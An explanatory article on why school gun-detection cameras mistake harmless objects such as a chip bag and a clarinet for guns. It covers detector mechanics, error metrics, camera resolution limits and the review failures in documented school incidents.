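# Why vision systems mistake harmless objects for guns, and what such errors mean for police use

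## How camera-based gun detection works and how its errors are counted

In October 2025, software on the security cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and police with guns drawn surrounded a group of students, as CBS News reported in *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. Similar software mistook a clarinet for a gun at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, and the school went into lockdown, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*.

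Both schools used a gun detector, a program that searches images from ordinary security cameras for visible firearms and gives each suspected one a score. Press reports and lawmakers often use the term "AI weapons detection" for both gun detectors and other products. Entrance scanners, such as Evolv's, use electromagnetic sensors to find metal on people as they walk through. Acoustic systems, such as ShotSpotter, locate a gunshot by its sound. A gun detector uses only images, so it cannot find a pistol in a backpack, and a harmless object that looks enough like a gun can set it off. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) lists spiral notebooks and water bottles as frequent causes of false alarms, but these appear to be mostly errors of entrance scanners and reveal little about cameras.

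Police also act on face recognition, which compares a face in a picture with stored photographs and returns the closest matches. Number-plate readers read the characters in a picture of a plate and check them against a list of wanted vehicles.

### From the camera to the officers

Gun detection software uses cameras that the customer already owns. It takes still images, or frames, from the video and examines them one at a time, either on a computer in the building or in a remote data centre. The software may not analyse video from every camera. Omnilert, whose product Kenwood used, told Undark for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that it recommends switching detection on for all eligible cameras "where feasible".

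Each frame goes to a detector, which in most products is a convolutional neural network, a program that has learned from many labelled pictures which patterns of pixels go with which objects. The network marks regions of the frame and gives each a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of a gun only if somebody has compared the scores with the outcomes and corrected any gap. The Kenwood students state in a lawsuit that their alert carried a 90 per cent confidence rating, as IBTimes UK reported in *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. That one error does not show that the score was faulty, because even if the scores matched the outcomes, one in ten detections scored 0.9 would be wrong.

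The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert, passing the suspected gun on to a person. A lower threshold catches more guns but also flags more harmless objects. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, told Blad that schools that turn the sensitivity down get fewer false alarms but risk missing weapons. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News, for *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, that its system sends on anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. This choice is reasonable if a false alarm takes a reviewer only a few seconds to dismiss, but much worse if the alarm can get past the reviewer.

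Who reviews a detection depends on the vendor and the contract. ZeroEyes, the company behind the Florida system, explains in *Visual Firearm Detection* that analysts in its own operations centre review every detection and alert the customer and the police only after confirming it. Omnilert lets customers choose its own monitoring centre, their own security staff or an outside monitoring company. In a market comparison that ranks its own product first, Omnilert says some smaller vendors leave the checking to the customer.

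Gun alerts in Baltimore County's schools went through two checks, one by Omnilert and one by the district's safety staff. In the CBS News report *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, an Omnilert spokesperson said the company verified the Kenwood image and forwarded it to the district's safety team within seconds. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* omits that step and describes a process that begins with an automatic alert. District safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the county police, or cancel it, in which case nothing more should happen. But the system also sends alerts and cancellations to principals and other staff "for awareness purposes", so an alert can reach the police without going through the reviewers, as happened at Kenwood.

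ZeroEyes (2026) promises officers a description of the person, the type of gun and the last known location "as quickly as 3 to 5 seconds from detection", though a later release (ZeroEyes, 2026) gives only "often in a matter of seconds". Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told CNN that his software detects a visible gun in under a second and in most cases starts an emergency response in less than 20 seconds (Musa, 2025, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*). These figures come from the vendors, and ZeroEyes' figure includes the human check, which at that speed can hardly be more than a glance at a picture.

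### Who sells gun detectors, and where they run

Undark names Omnilert, ZeroEyes and VOLT AI as the main suppliers. Omnilert, based in Virginia, started in 2004 by selling mass-notification systems. Former Navy SEALs and technologists founded ZeroEyes near Philadelphia in 2018. Schools are the best-known customers, but ZeroEyes' customers also include hospitals, transit systems, retailers, factories and the US Department of Defense.

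It is hard to establish how widely the software is used in 2026, because no federal agency tracks it, as Blad notes, and the available totals come from the sellers. Omnilert told Undark that more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its gun detector. ZeroEyes gives no count of schools. In its July 2026 release, it claims "thousands of locations" in the United States, Mexico, the Caribbean, Latin America and India, without defining a location, which could be a campus or a car park. Jacobs reports that ZeroEyes operates in 43 states, and the company lists a February 2026 trade-press article about its deployment in British schools.

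Baltimore County's school system says it has over 7,000 cameras, while Maryland's Inspector General for Education counted 9,500, according to The Baltimore Banner. The district pays Omnilert $2.6 million over three years, or roughly $90 to $125 per camera per year, depending on the count used. Seminole County, the Florida district where a clarinet set off an alarm, pays ZeroEyes $250,000 for its subscription.

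State funding has supported the market for gun detection systems. Kansas considered grants of up to $5 million for them in 2024, and Lieb and Hanna (2024), in *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states*, found that the conditions in several states seemed to fit a single vendor. Jacobs writes that such laws have in effect locked in ZeroEyes, a company that has published little about its accuracy or false alarms. In July 2026 ZeroEyes announced a sale to a Kansas district that paid with a state grant. A district can therefore buy a gun detector without anyone involved in the purchase having seen an independent measurement of its errors.

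### Counting the errors

A false alarm is an alert where no gun was present. A miss is a gun that was present but produced no alert. Precision is the share of alerts triggered by real guns, and recall is the share of visible guns that produce an alert. This table uses invented counts for a detector that has examined a million objects, ten of them guns.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gun visible | 8 | 2 (misses) |
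| No gun | 92 (false alarms) | 999,898 |

Precision here is 8 out of 100 alerts, or 8 per cent. Recall is 8 out of 10 guns, or 80 per cent. The detector was right about 99.99 per cent of all objects, but almost all of these were harmless objects that it correctly ignored (the bottom right-hand cell).

"False positive rate" can mean two different things. Statisticians normally divide the false alarms by all the cases without a gun, which gives 92 out of 999,990, or about 0.009 per cent. Omnilert's glossary defines it as the percentage of alerts that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision and comes to 92 per cent. A buyer who is told that a system has a low false positive rate should ask which definition the seller means.

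Precision also depends on whether errors are counted before or after human review. Suppose a reviewer passes on all 8 guns in the table and cancels 88 of the 92 false alarms. The police then receive 12 alerts, 8 of them for real guns, and precision rises from 8 per cent to 67 per cent with no change in the software. Vendors that check every detection themselves can quote the later figure. In a brochure on the Iowa legislature's website, ZeroEyes goes further and claims that human verification will "ensure no false alerts", but the clarinet case is a counterexample.

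Detection figures also depend on what a company counts as a gun. The January 2026 release by ZeroEyes announced more than 1,000 confirmed firearm detections since 2023, but a company spokesperson told Undark that the total included both real and fake guns. In another release, ZeroEyes (2026) presented an alert on a student's plastic water gun as a success, though it was a false alarm under the definitions above. The company's view has some merit, since a school may well want to know about a convincing replica, but a precision figure that includes toys is not comparable with one that leaves them out. Whether the guns were real or fake, readers cannot calculate precision or recall from the number of detections without also knowing the number of false alarms and misses.

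The best field figure comes from Baltimore County, where staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023 and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's report. The Kenwood students' lawsuit presents this as a false positive figure of more than 99 per cent, as WSVN reported in *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That is probably close, but an alert that requires no call to the police can still be correct, such as when a camera detects a school police officer's holstered pistol.

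Misses are harder to count than false alarms. Every false alarm leaves a picture and a record, but a miss leaves no record unless somebody later finds or fires the gun. When a student shot two schoolmates at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, one of them fatally, Omnilert's software raised no alert. District officials said that he was too far from the cameras, and the company's chief executive said that the gun was not visible, according to Musa. The system missed the gun on either account, but if the company is right, the miss doesn't count against its recall. Recall covers only guns that the cameras could see, so a system can have excellent recall even if its cameras are in the wrong places.

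### Look-alike objects and unfamiliar inputs

These counts treat all false alarms alike, though they can arise in different ways. The difference comes from closed-set classification, in which a network assigns every input a label from a list fixed before training. A detector with the labels "handgun", "rifle", "phone", "umbrella" and "background" puts every part of every frame under one of those five. It learns "background" from the developers' examples of things that don't matter, and the label is not reserved for objects missing from the training pictures. A network trained without pictures of clarinets will therefore still give a clarinet one of the five labels, depending on which learned patterns it matches. The result is usually harmless, because only a gun label above the threshold raises an alert, but sometimes the label will be "rifle".

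Some false alarms happen when a system confuses two kinds of object it was trained on. Even if the training data contained many phones and pistols, a dark phone held in a fist twenty metres from the camera can produce nearly the same pixels as a small pistol. Better training reduces these errors up to a point, but where the pixels are the same, no classifier can distinguish the two objects from that frame alone. Telling them apart then requires a sharper camera, a later frame or a person who knows what is happening in the scene.

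The other way is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which shows a kind of object or a set of conditions that the training data did not represent. Researchers call a new kind of object a semantic shift. The clarinet would be one if the training pictures included no clarinets. A covariate shift is a familiar kind of object under new conditions, such as a phone under infrared light at night when all the phones in training appeared by day.

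Confusion and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs require different remedies, though people often treat both as a sign that the software needs more training. To reduce confusion, developers can add hard negatives, which are harmless training examples that the network tends to take for guns, or the operator can raise the threshold and accept more misses. But more pictures of phones may not stop the system from mistaking a clarinet for a gun. For unfamiliar objects, the system needs a way to detect unusual inputs and decline to classify them, which is called abstention. For unfamiliar conditions, it may need training pictures from the cameras it will be used with. The type of error also affects how to interpret the confidence score. A middling score for a phone that could be a pistol can fairly reflect how similar the two look, but the score's reliability is untested for objects unlike anything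 in training.

The chip bag error could be any of these. If the training data included crumpled bags in people's hands, labeled "no gun", then the network confused two kinds of object it had been trained on. If the data included no such bags, the alarm came from a semantic shift. If it included bags, but none under evening light from a camera at that height and angle, the alarm came from a covariate shift. According to The Baltimore Banner, a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other issues with the image, while the inspector general pointed to the position and angle of the student's hand. Neither explanation shows which kind of error it was, because that depends on the training data, which vendors do not publish. In one comparison, Omnilert lists "limited transparency around dataset composition" among the weaknesses of ZeroEyes but gives no inventory of its own data.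 Training the software on chip bags may therefore be the right response to Kenwood, or Omnilert may already have had thousands of them in its data.

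## Three documented failures in schools

Safety staff in Baltimore County dismissed the alert about the bag of chips within two minutes, yet armed police arrived at Kenwood High School 17 minutes later. In Florida, the analysts responsible for catching false alerts also mistook the clarinet in the picture for a rifle. At Antioch High School in Nashville, the software raised no alert about a real pistol, so nobody had anything to check.

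### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting for a ride home with three friends after football practice. His coach had given him a bag of Cool Ranch Doritos, according to the complaint the four students filed in November 2026. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026) summarises the complaint. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), except the dispatch time, which the students allege.

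| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's system issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. (alleged) | Police send officers to the school |
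| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Some press coverage, including the CBS News story on the lawsuit, puts the cancellation after the search rather than before it. The district, Omnilert and the students all say it came within about two minutes of the alert.

Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image first. The students allege that the team approved it, and that the district had set up the system to notify administrators and police after such an approval. Omnilert doesn't dispute that its team approved the image, and its spokesperson told CBS News in 2025 that it closely resembled a gun. According to the complaint, the district's reviewers then recognised a bag of chips. The two groups may have been answering different questions, since Omnilert forwards anything that could be a firearm and the district's staff had to decide whether this was one. The district's reviewers may also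 have seen more than a single picture. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, describes them as reviewing camera footage.

Human review had worked by 7:06, but the notification system around it failed. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of the report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. Most of them had no part in deciding whether it was real. The principal, one of the recipients, opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the picture. The cancellation arrived as another text. Investigators concluded that someone zooming in on a hand on a phone screen could easily overlook the second message.

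Accounts differ on whether the principal knew of the cancellation. She told investigators that she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and heard from police that they had cleared the grounds. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that she overrode the cancellation, which implies that she knew. According to International Business Times UK, the complaint alleges only that she did not acknowledge the notice, opened the original alert more than ten minutes later and sent a screenshot to the school resource officer. In her letter to families, quoted by CBS News, she mentioned the cancellation and then her call to the officer, without explaining how the two were related.

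In both accounts, the system let a recipient act on an alert that the safety office had already canceled. Omnilert said after the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The students allege that the original alert still opened normally more than ten minutes after the cancellation. If so, Omnilert's product did little to keep it canceled. A cancellation notice stamped across the picture would have been much harder to miss than a second text.

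The message also became more definite as people passed it on. The principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News. The resource officer called the precinct because it was after school hours, and the first patrol officer arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. That description omitted the software's score, the principal's doubt and the cancellation.

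The police department had the information it needed to stop the response. One of the three people who cancelled the alert was a police sergeant. If Omnilert is right that the cancellation went to everyone who received the alert, ten members of the department received it. The students' lawyer asked why none of them told the officers on their way to the school. The students also allege that those officers had the picture and did not look at it properly before drawing their guns. WMAR-2 News reported a related criticism from the inspector general, that the school system loses control over what happens to the alert once police become involved.

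At least six police cars came, according to the complaint, and officers ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school* describes body-camera footage in which officers noticed a blue Doritos bag in a bin about three minutes after stopping the students. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes an officer telling the students as he left, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". The original alert was about twenty minutes old by then, and a frightened teenager who ran could still have been shot because of it.

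Baltimore County's superintendent at the time said the program had done what it was supposed to do, which was to signal an alert and have people check it. That fairly describes the first two minutes, but the failure came from the district's choices about who would receive alerts and how much those people would know about them.

### What set off the Kenwood alert

The inspector general, the company and the students give different accounts of what triggered the system. According to the inspector general's report, it "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat" and reacted to the movement of Allen's hand, including its position and angle. Investigators described an unidentified item near the hip or pocket, tilted a little and sticking out slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert blamed the lighting and other problems with the image, while the students allege that the software flagged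 the bag with 90 per cent confidence.

The inspector general's account is an official finding, though it concerns the inner workings of a commercial product. Omnilert knows the product best but has a stake in the explanation, and no court has yet tested the complaint's allegations. The accounts also overlap, because a picture of a small object in a hand includes the hand, the object and the light on both, and any combination of the three could have raised the score above the threshold.

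Allen's description fits the inspector general's emphasis on the hand. "It was two hands and one finger out," he told a local television station, as Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* (2025) reported. An officer on the body-camera footage guessed that the way the students were eating had set off the alert. The inspector general also referred to movement, which is harder to explain. A detector that examines frames one at a time can respond to a hand's position but not its movement, so either the product also compares frames or investigators used the word loosely.

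Omnilert could narrow down the cause by rescoring the original frame with the bag blanked out, then with the fingers or the lighting altered, to see which change brings the score below the threshold. None of the three accounts, as reported, includes such a test. If the bag's shape and shine were responsible, training on pictures of chip bags might help. If the pose was enough, almost any small object held the same way could cause a false alarm, including a phone. That would count against Omnilert's advertised claim, reported by The New Republic, that its software distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects.

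According to the district's timeline, three officials had reviewed the alert and cancelled it, and police came because of a phone call made without the officials' knowledge. This undercuts an argument Tom's Hardware had made a few days earlier, shortly after the incident, that it was hard to fault the process if police also thought the photograph looked enough like a gun to send eight cars. When police showed Allen the picture, he disagreed that the object looked like a gun.

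### The inspector general's findings on training and bias

The district told investigators that administrators, principals and assistant principals had received in-person training before Omnilert went live. The inspector general couldn't verify this, because the district produced no attendance logs. The Baltimore Banner reports that investigators found only a few meetings on the alert system and no individual training. UA.News reports that the inspector general found the Kenwood principal had received no Omnilert training. This account of the report is second-hand, but it is consistent with the missing records.

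Training would have mattered particularly when the principal had a picture of a possible gun on her phone. She needed to know that the safety office would decide how to respond and that her copy was for information only. People who don't know this will reasonably call the police.

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. The first two changes will probably help more than the third. If fewer people receive an alert, fewer can act on it by mistake, and an app can show everyone the same picture and status. Training helps only if people remember it when they believe a student may be armed.

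The inspector general was also responding to complaints that the software targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour. All four teenagers at Kenwood are Black. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software does not consider a person's race or gender and focuses on a moving object.

This reasoning supports a narrower conclusion than the finding suggests. A detector can make more mistakes about one group than another without receiving race as an input, because skin tone changes the contrast between a hand and the object in it, and the network works from those pixels. To test whether this happens with Omnilert, investigators could compare false alarms across groups on the same cameras, or photograph people with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same light and compare the scores. Neither The Baltimore Banner nor WMAR-2 News describes any such comparison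 in the report. One false alarm about a Black student does not establish bias either, so the question remains open.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part. He doubts the software's reliability with dark-skinned people, and he asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities had the students been white. A finding about the software cannot answer that question, because it concerns how people handled the alert.

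### Lawton Chiles Middle School, 9 December 2025

Seven weeks after Kenwood, a student in camouflage at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, held a clarinet like a shouldered rifle. ZeroEyes' software flagged it. The company's analysts confirmed it as a gun, and the school went into lockdown.

In this case, human review failed. The network and the analysts made the same mistake, probably for much the same reason, since a long dark tube at the shoulder looks like a rifle. The camouflage may also have influenced the analysts. Unlike in Baltimore County, where the reviewers are local, ZeroEyes' own analysts decide to alert the police, without first asking somebody at the school who might know that the student plays in the band. Baltimore County's reviewers took up to two minutes to cancel the Kenwood alert, and a check that long would take away much of the speed ZeroEyes advertises.

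ZeroEyes maintained that alerting was right because the student was holding the instrument like a rifle. An analyst who sees what appears to be a rifle in a school, it argued, should send help and let people at the scene sort it out, because hesitating over a real gun could lead to deaths. Suppose that missing a real gun is 99 times as bad as sending police to a harmless student. To minimise expected harm, an analyst should then alert whenever the chance of a gun is above 1 per cent. An analyst who sees a student in camouflage with a clarinet at the shoulder could easily put the chance higher than that.

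This is a serious argument, and it may well justify the analysts' decision to alert, given the picture they had. But the alert was still a false alarm. A company that follows the rule strictly must expect to be wrong often, because 99 in 100 of the cases that only just pass a 1 per cent test will involve no gun. That is difficult to reconcile with ZeroEyes' claim that its human checks prevent false alerts.

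The result also depends heavily on the figure of 99, which in turn depends on how dangerous an armed response to a school is. The guns drawn at Kenwood suggest that a false alarm can itself put a student's life at risk. If missing a gun is only nine times as bad as a needless response, the analyst should wait until the chance of a real gun reaches 10 per cent. Analysts may also have a third option, which is to check the next few seconds of video or another camera. This delays the response if the gun is real, but a different angle might have shown that the clarinet was not a gun.

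### Antioch High School, 22 January 2025

Antioch High School had Omnilert's software on its cameras and no traditional metal detectors when Solomon Henderson, a 17-year-old student, opened fire in the cafeteria, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself.

The district said the shooter was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert maintains that the gun was not visible to them. In either case, the software missed the gun because it had no usable picture of it, not because it mistook the gun for something harmless. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the pistol appeared in a frame but occupied only a few pixels, a sharper or closer camera could have helped. A lower detection threshold might have helped too, but with more false alarms. If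 the pistol never appeared in a frame, no software setting would have helped.

Landymore reports in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that in May 2026 Antonyous Henin, a student injured in the shooting, sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the company that installed and maintained the equipment. Henin alleges that the software failed to detect the handgun when Henderson brought it into the cafeteria, which could mean that the gun was in view there. His allegations against the installer concern how it configured, tested and maintained the system, and these could matter more than the network's accuracy if the cameras were badly placed or set up. Video from the cafeteria would do much to settle whether the software or the installation was at fault, because it would show how long the pistol was in view and how large it appeared.

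Henin's lawyers also say Omnilert advertised the product as able to "detect firearms — both indoors and outdoors — before a shot is fired". A gun detector can do this only if the gun is drawn, in view of a camera and close enough to recognise for some time before the first shot. The lawyers allege that after the shooting Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added warnings about false alerts. Omnilert's chief executive acknowledged that the system "does not work perfectly all the time".

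Within days, Nashville's school district installed Evolv's entrance scanners at Antioch, and it later approved expanding weapons detection to all its high schools. Unlike the cameras, these scanners can find a hidden gun, but only at the entrances that have them.

### Other alerts and confirmed detections

Baltimore County had another alert less than three weeks after Kenwood. According to a report by the local news site Patch, collected in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, police went to Parkville High School on 7 November 2025 after a security system reported a possible gun. Students moved to another part of the school, and officers found no threat. Staff had held a safety update meeting two days earlier. The short account in the database doesn't show whether the district's reviewers validated the alert, which would mean the procedure worked as intended and the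 picture was misleading, or whether the alert again reached the police by another route.

Successes are harder to verify than failures. Julian Jones, the Baltimore County councilman who asked for a review after Kenwood, said the schools and police had shown him examples in which Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes". The Baltimore County Public Schools statement that quotes him gives no school, date or weapon, so nobody outside the review can tell whether any example involved a real gun. ZeroEyes' published total, which includes fake guns, is no easier to check.

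To check a detection, outsiders would need a recovered weapon, a record of when the alert went out, and evidence that the software detected the gun before a witness saw it. An alert sent after somebody has already called the police about the gun confirms the threat but gives no early warning.

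## What the camera and the detector can see of a small object in a hand

A pistol takes up very little of a security camera's picture. A lens with a 90-degree view covers a width equal to twice the distance, so at 15 metres it covers 30 metres. Full HD video is 1,920 pixels wide, so each metre gets 64 pixels, and a 20-centimetre pistol held side-on spans about 13 pixels.

Many detectors also shrink the frame before examining it. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos*, used the detector YOLOv11, which converts every frame to 640 by 640 pixels. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reports results at the same size for two detectors from the same family. Shrinking a frame from 1,920 pixels to 640 divides the pistol's length by three, to about 4 pixels.

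| Distance from camera | Width of scene | Pistol in the full frame | Pistol in a 640-pixel frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 10 m | 38 pixels | 13 pixels |
| 10 m | 20 m | 19 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 15 m | 30 m | 13 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 30 m | 60 m | 6 pixels | 2 pixels |

These are best cases because they assume a side view. A pistol pointed straight at the camera shows only its end, which is a few centimetres across and covers about 2 pixels at 15 metres, even before the image is shrunk. Nashville's school district said the Antioch shooter was too far from the cameras, and with a wide lens, the other side of a cafeteria can be too far.

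A narrower lens helps a good deal. With a 30-degree view, the camera covers a width of only 8 metres at a distance of 15 metres, and the pistol spans 48 pixels, but most of the room is out of view. A sharper camera may not help at all. A 4K camera records twice as many pixels across the pistol, but if the software still shrinks the whole frame to 640 pixels, the network receives the same 4. The software can avoid this by cutting the frame into tiles and examining each at full size. A full HD frame needs six 640-pixel tiles, so this takes roughly six times the computing. Before buying new cameras, a school should therefore ask the vendor what image size the network receives.

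### What the hand, the light and the video file take away

The hand hides much of the gun. *CCTV-Gun* (Yellapragada, Li and colleagues, 2023), which presents a set of test images for handgun detectors, notes that in many pictures of real crimes only the barrel is visible, as a thin rectangle. Many harmless objects, such as a phone seen edge-on, also look like a thin dark rectangle in a fist.

Movement blurs the remaining detail. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels almost 7 centimetres during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second. At 15 metres from the camera, that is about 4 pixels, or a third of the pistol's length. In a dim corridor, a camera must either lengthen the exposure, which adds blur, or amplify the signal, which adds speckle. Glare from a reflection can also turn a patch of pixels pure white and erase any shape inside it.

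Then the camera compresses the video to save space. The common H.264 format works on blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and discards fine detail within them, and a 13-pixel pistol can fit inside one block. Salazar González, Zaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time gun detection in CCTV*, note that compression, movement and occlusion degrade images of small objects more, because those images contain less information to begin with.

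### When a phone and a pistol give the same picture

Suppose a camera records the same dark smudge, 13 pixels long, in a thousand hands. In 990 cases the object is a phone and in 10 it is a pistol. A classifier receives the same input each time, so it must give the same output. If it raises an alert, it produces 990 false alarms, and if it does not, it misses 10 guns. More training cannot change this, because the image does not contain the information needed to tell the phones from the pistols.

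Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach the irreducible error, or Bayes error. For a given picture *x*, the rule with the fewest errors picks the more probable answer, and it is wrong with probability

min { P(gun | *x*), P(no gun | *x*) }.

The irreducible error is the average of this quantity over all the camera's pictures. For the smudge it is 1 per cent, which the classifier achieves by never raising an alert. An operator who worries more about missing a gun may prefer to alert every time and accept the 990 false alarms. Two pictures rarely match pixel for pixel, but this makes little difference when they differ only by random noise, which is unrelated to what the person is holding.

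Some error is irreducible because a particular image lacks the necessary detail, but a later frame or a second camera can still provide it. A person looking at the same still image faces much the same limit as the network, even if they are better at using the surroundings to identify the object.

It is hard to say how much of the error on real cameras no detector could avoid. Salazar González and colleagues concluded that some of their frames would be difficult even for a human. Showing people the shrunken pictures that the network receives and counting their mistakes would be an easy way to get a rough estimate. Some benchmarks leave out the hardest cases. In *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning*, Olmos, Tabik and Herrera (2017) counted a pistol in their test videos only if a human eye could recognise it, so a better detector could in principle have avoided every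 miss they recorded.

### One frame through an object detector

In the first stage, feature extraction, a convolutional network passes small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the frame. The early filters respond to edges and colours, and later ones respond to combinations of these, such as a corner or a barrel-like shape. The network also reduces the resolution as it goes. VGG-16, the network that Olmos and colleagues used, halves it five times, so each position in its final map covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. By then, a 13-pixel pistol has merged with the hand and the sleeve. Designers reduce this loss with a feature pyramid, which combines the coarse final maps with finer ones from earlier layers. Salazar González and colleagues report that adding one to Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, raised its score on small objects by 12.9 points.

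Next the detector needs candidate boxes, regions that might contain an object. Older systems slid a window across the picture and classified every position, about 10,000 of them. When Olmos and colleagues tried this, a single small picture took 1.5 seconds. In the same study, Faster R-CNN took about 0.19 seconds per picture, because one part of the network proposes a limited number of promising regions and another part classifies only those. The YOLO ("you only look once") family skips the proposals and predicts boxes directly from every cell of a grid. YOLOv11 lays three grids over its 640-pixel frame, 8,400 cells in all. The cells are 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide, depending on the grid, so the 4-pixel pistol from the table is half as wide as the smallest cell.

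The network adjusts the edges of each candidate box and gives it a score for each label. Nearly all boxes score close to zero for "gun". But a real gun usually produces high scores in several neighbouring boxes, so the software has to measure how much the boxes overlap to remove duplicates.

The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a pistol fills a box of 12 by 8 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size 4 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 8 × 8 = 64 pixels and cover 96 + 96 − 64 = 128 in total, so the IoU is 0.5. The same 4-pixel error on a person who fills a box of 60 by 160 pixels gives an IoU of 0.88.

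Duplicate removal, or non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, the default limits were 0.6 for one YOLO version and 0.7 for another. With either setting, two boxes that lie 4 pixels apart on the same small pistol would both survive, because their IoU is 0.5. A benchmark counts the extra box as a false positive, though it would matter little to a person reviewing the image. Finally, the software compares the scores of the surviving boxes with the alert threshold.

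Transformer detectors need no separate step to suppress duplicate detections. A transformer is a network that can relate every part of an image to every other part, an operation called attention. Bustamante and Gutiérrez (2025), in *Enhancing Real-Time Detection Transformer (RT-DETR) for Handgun Detection on Nvidia Jetson*, describe how such a detector produces a fixed number of predictions, each with one box and its label. During training, a matching procedure pairs every real object with exactly one prediction, so the network learns to report each object once. YOLOv10 also works without a suppression step, so this is no longer a clear difference between the YOLO and transformer families.

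Attention might help with small objects, since the way a person stands can make a smudge in the hand more or less likely to be a gun. But it takes far more computation at high resolution, because a map of 80 by 80 positions has about 41 million pairs to compare, while a map of 20 by 20 has 160,000. RT-DETR, the design that Bustamante and Gutiérrez adapted for a small computer near the camera, therefore applies attention only to its coarsest map, which retains the least detail of a pistol, and brings in the finer maps by ordinary convolution. The two researchers report that improving how the maps are combined produced a gain of more than 17 per cent on small firearms over their earlier version.

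### How researchers score a detector

Precision and recall depend on where the operator sets the threshold, so researchers usually report average precision (AP), which covers all thresholds. To compute it, they rank all the detector's boxes on the test images by score. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a real gun is high enough. Moving down the list is like lowering the threshold. Recall rises as the detector finds more guns, and precision generally falls as it makes more errors. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve.

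In a small example, a test set contains four guns and the detector produces five boxes. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct box, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth gun, which contributes zero. Average precision (AP) is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69, which papers often write as 69.

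AP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, and AP75 requires at least 0.75. In many papers, plain AP is an average over several such thresholds and is lower than AP50. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object classes, so if a detector has only the class "weapon", its mAP equals its AP.

AP is useful for comparing detectors on the same images, and even more useful for comparing one detector on different images. But an AP50 of 57 does not mean the detector finds 57 per cent of guns, and it does not give the number of false alarms per day. A school runs its detector at one threshold, on video that almost never contains a gun, whereas many test sets have a gun in nearly every picture.

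### From web pictures to working cameras

In *Automated Detection of Firearms and Knives in a CCTV Image* (2016), Grega, Matiolański and colleagues report an early test on surveillance footage in which their algorithm detected the firearm in only 36 per cent of the frames that showed one. It raised no false alarms in a video without weapons. Yellapragada and colleagues observe that all the footage came from one room with one actor, so these results are weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform elsewhere.

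Olmos and colleagues applied deep learning to the problem a year later. They trained Faster R-CNN on 3,000 pictures of pistols from the web and tested it on 608 other pictures, half of which showed pistols. The detector found all 304 pistols, but it also reported a pistol in 57 of the 304 pictures without one, nearly one in five. On seven low-quality videos, most of them film clips, recall ranged from 11 to 60 per cent. The detector missed pistols that moved fast, lay in the background or appeared in dim frames.

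The researchers then required five detections in a row before an alarm, and with this rule the detector raised the alarm in 27 of 30 scenes. That is much better than one would expect from the recall figures, partly because a detector has many chances to spot a gun that stays in view. But the researchers had also picked scenes in which the pistols were clearly visible.

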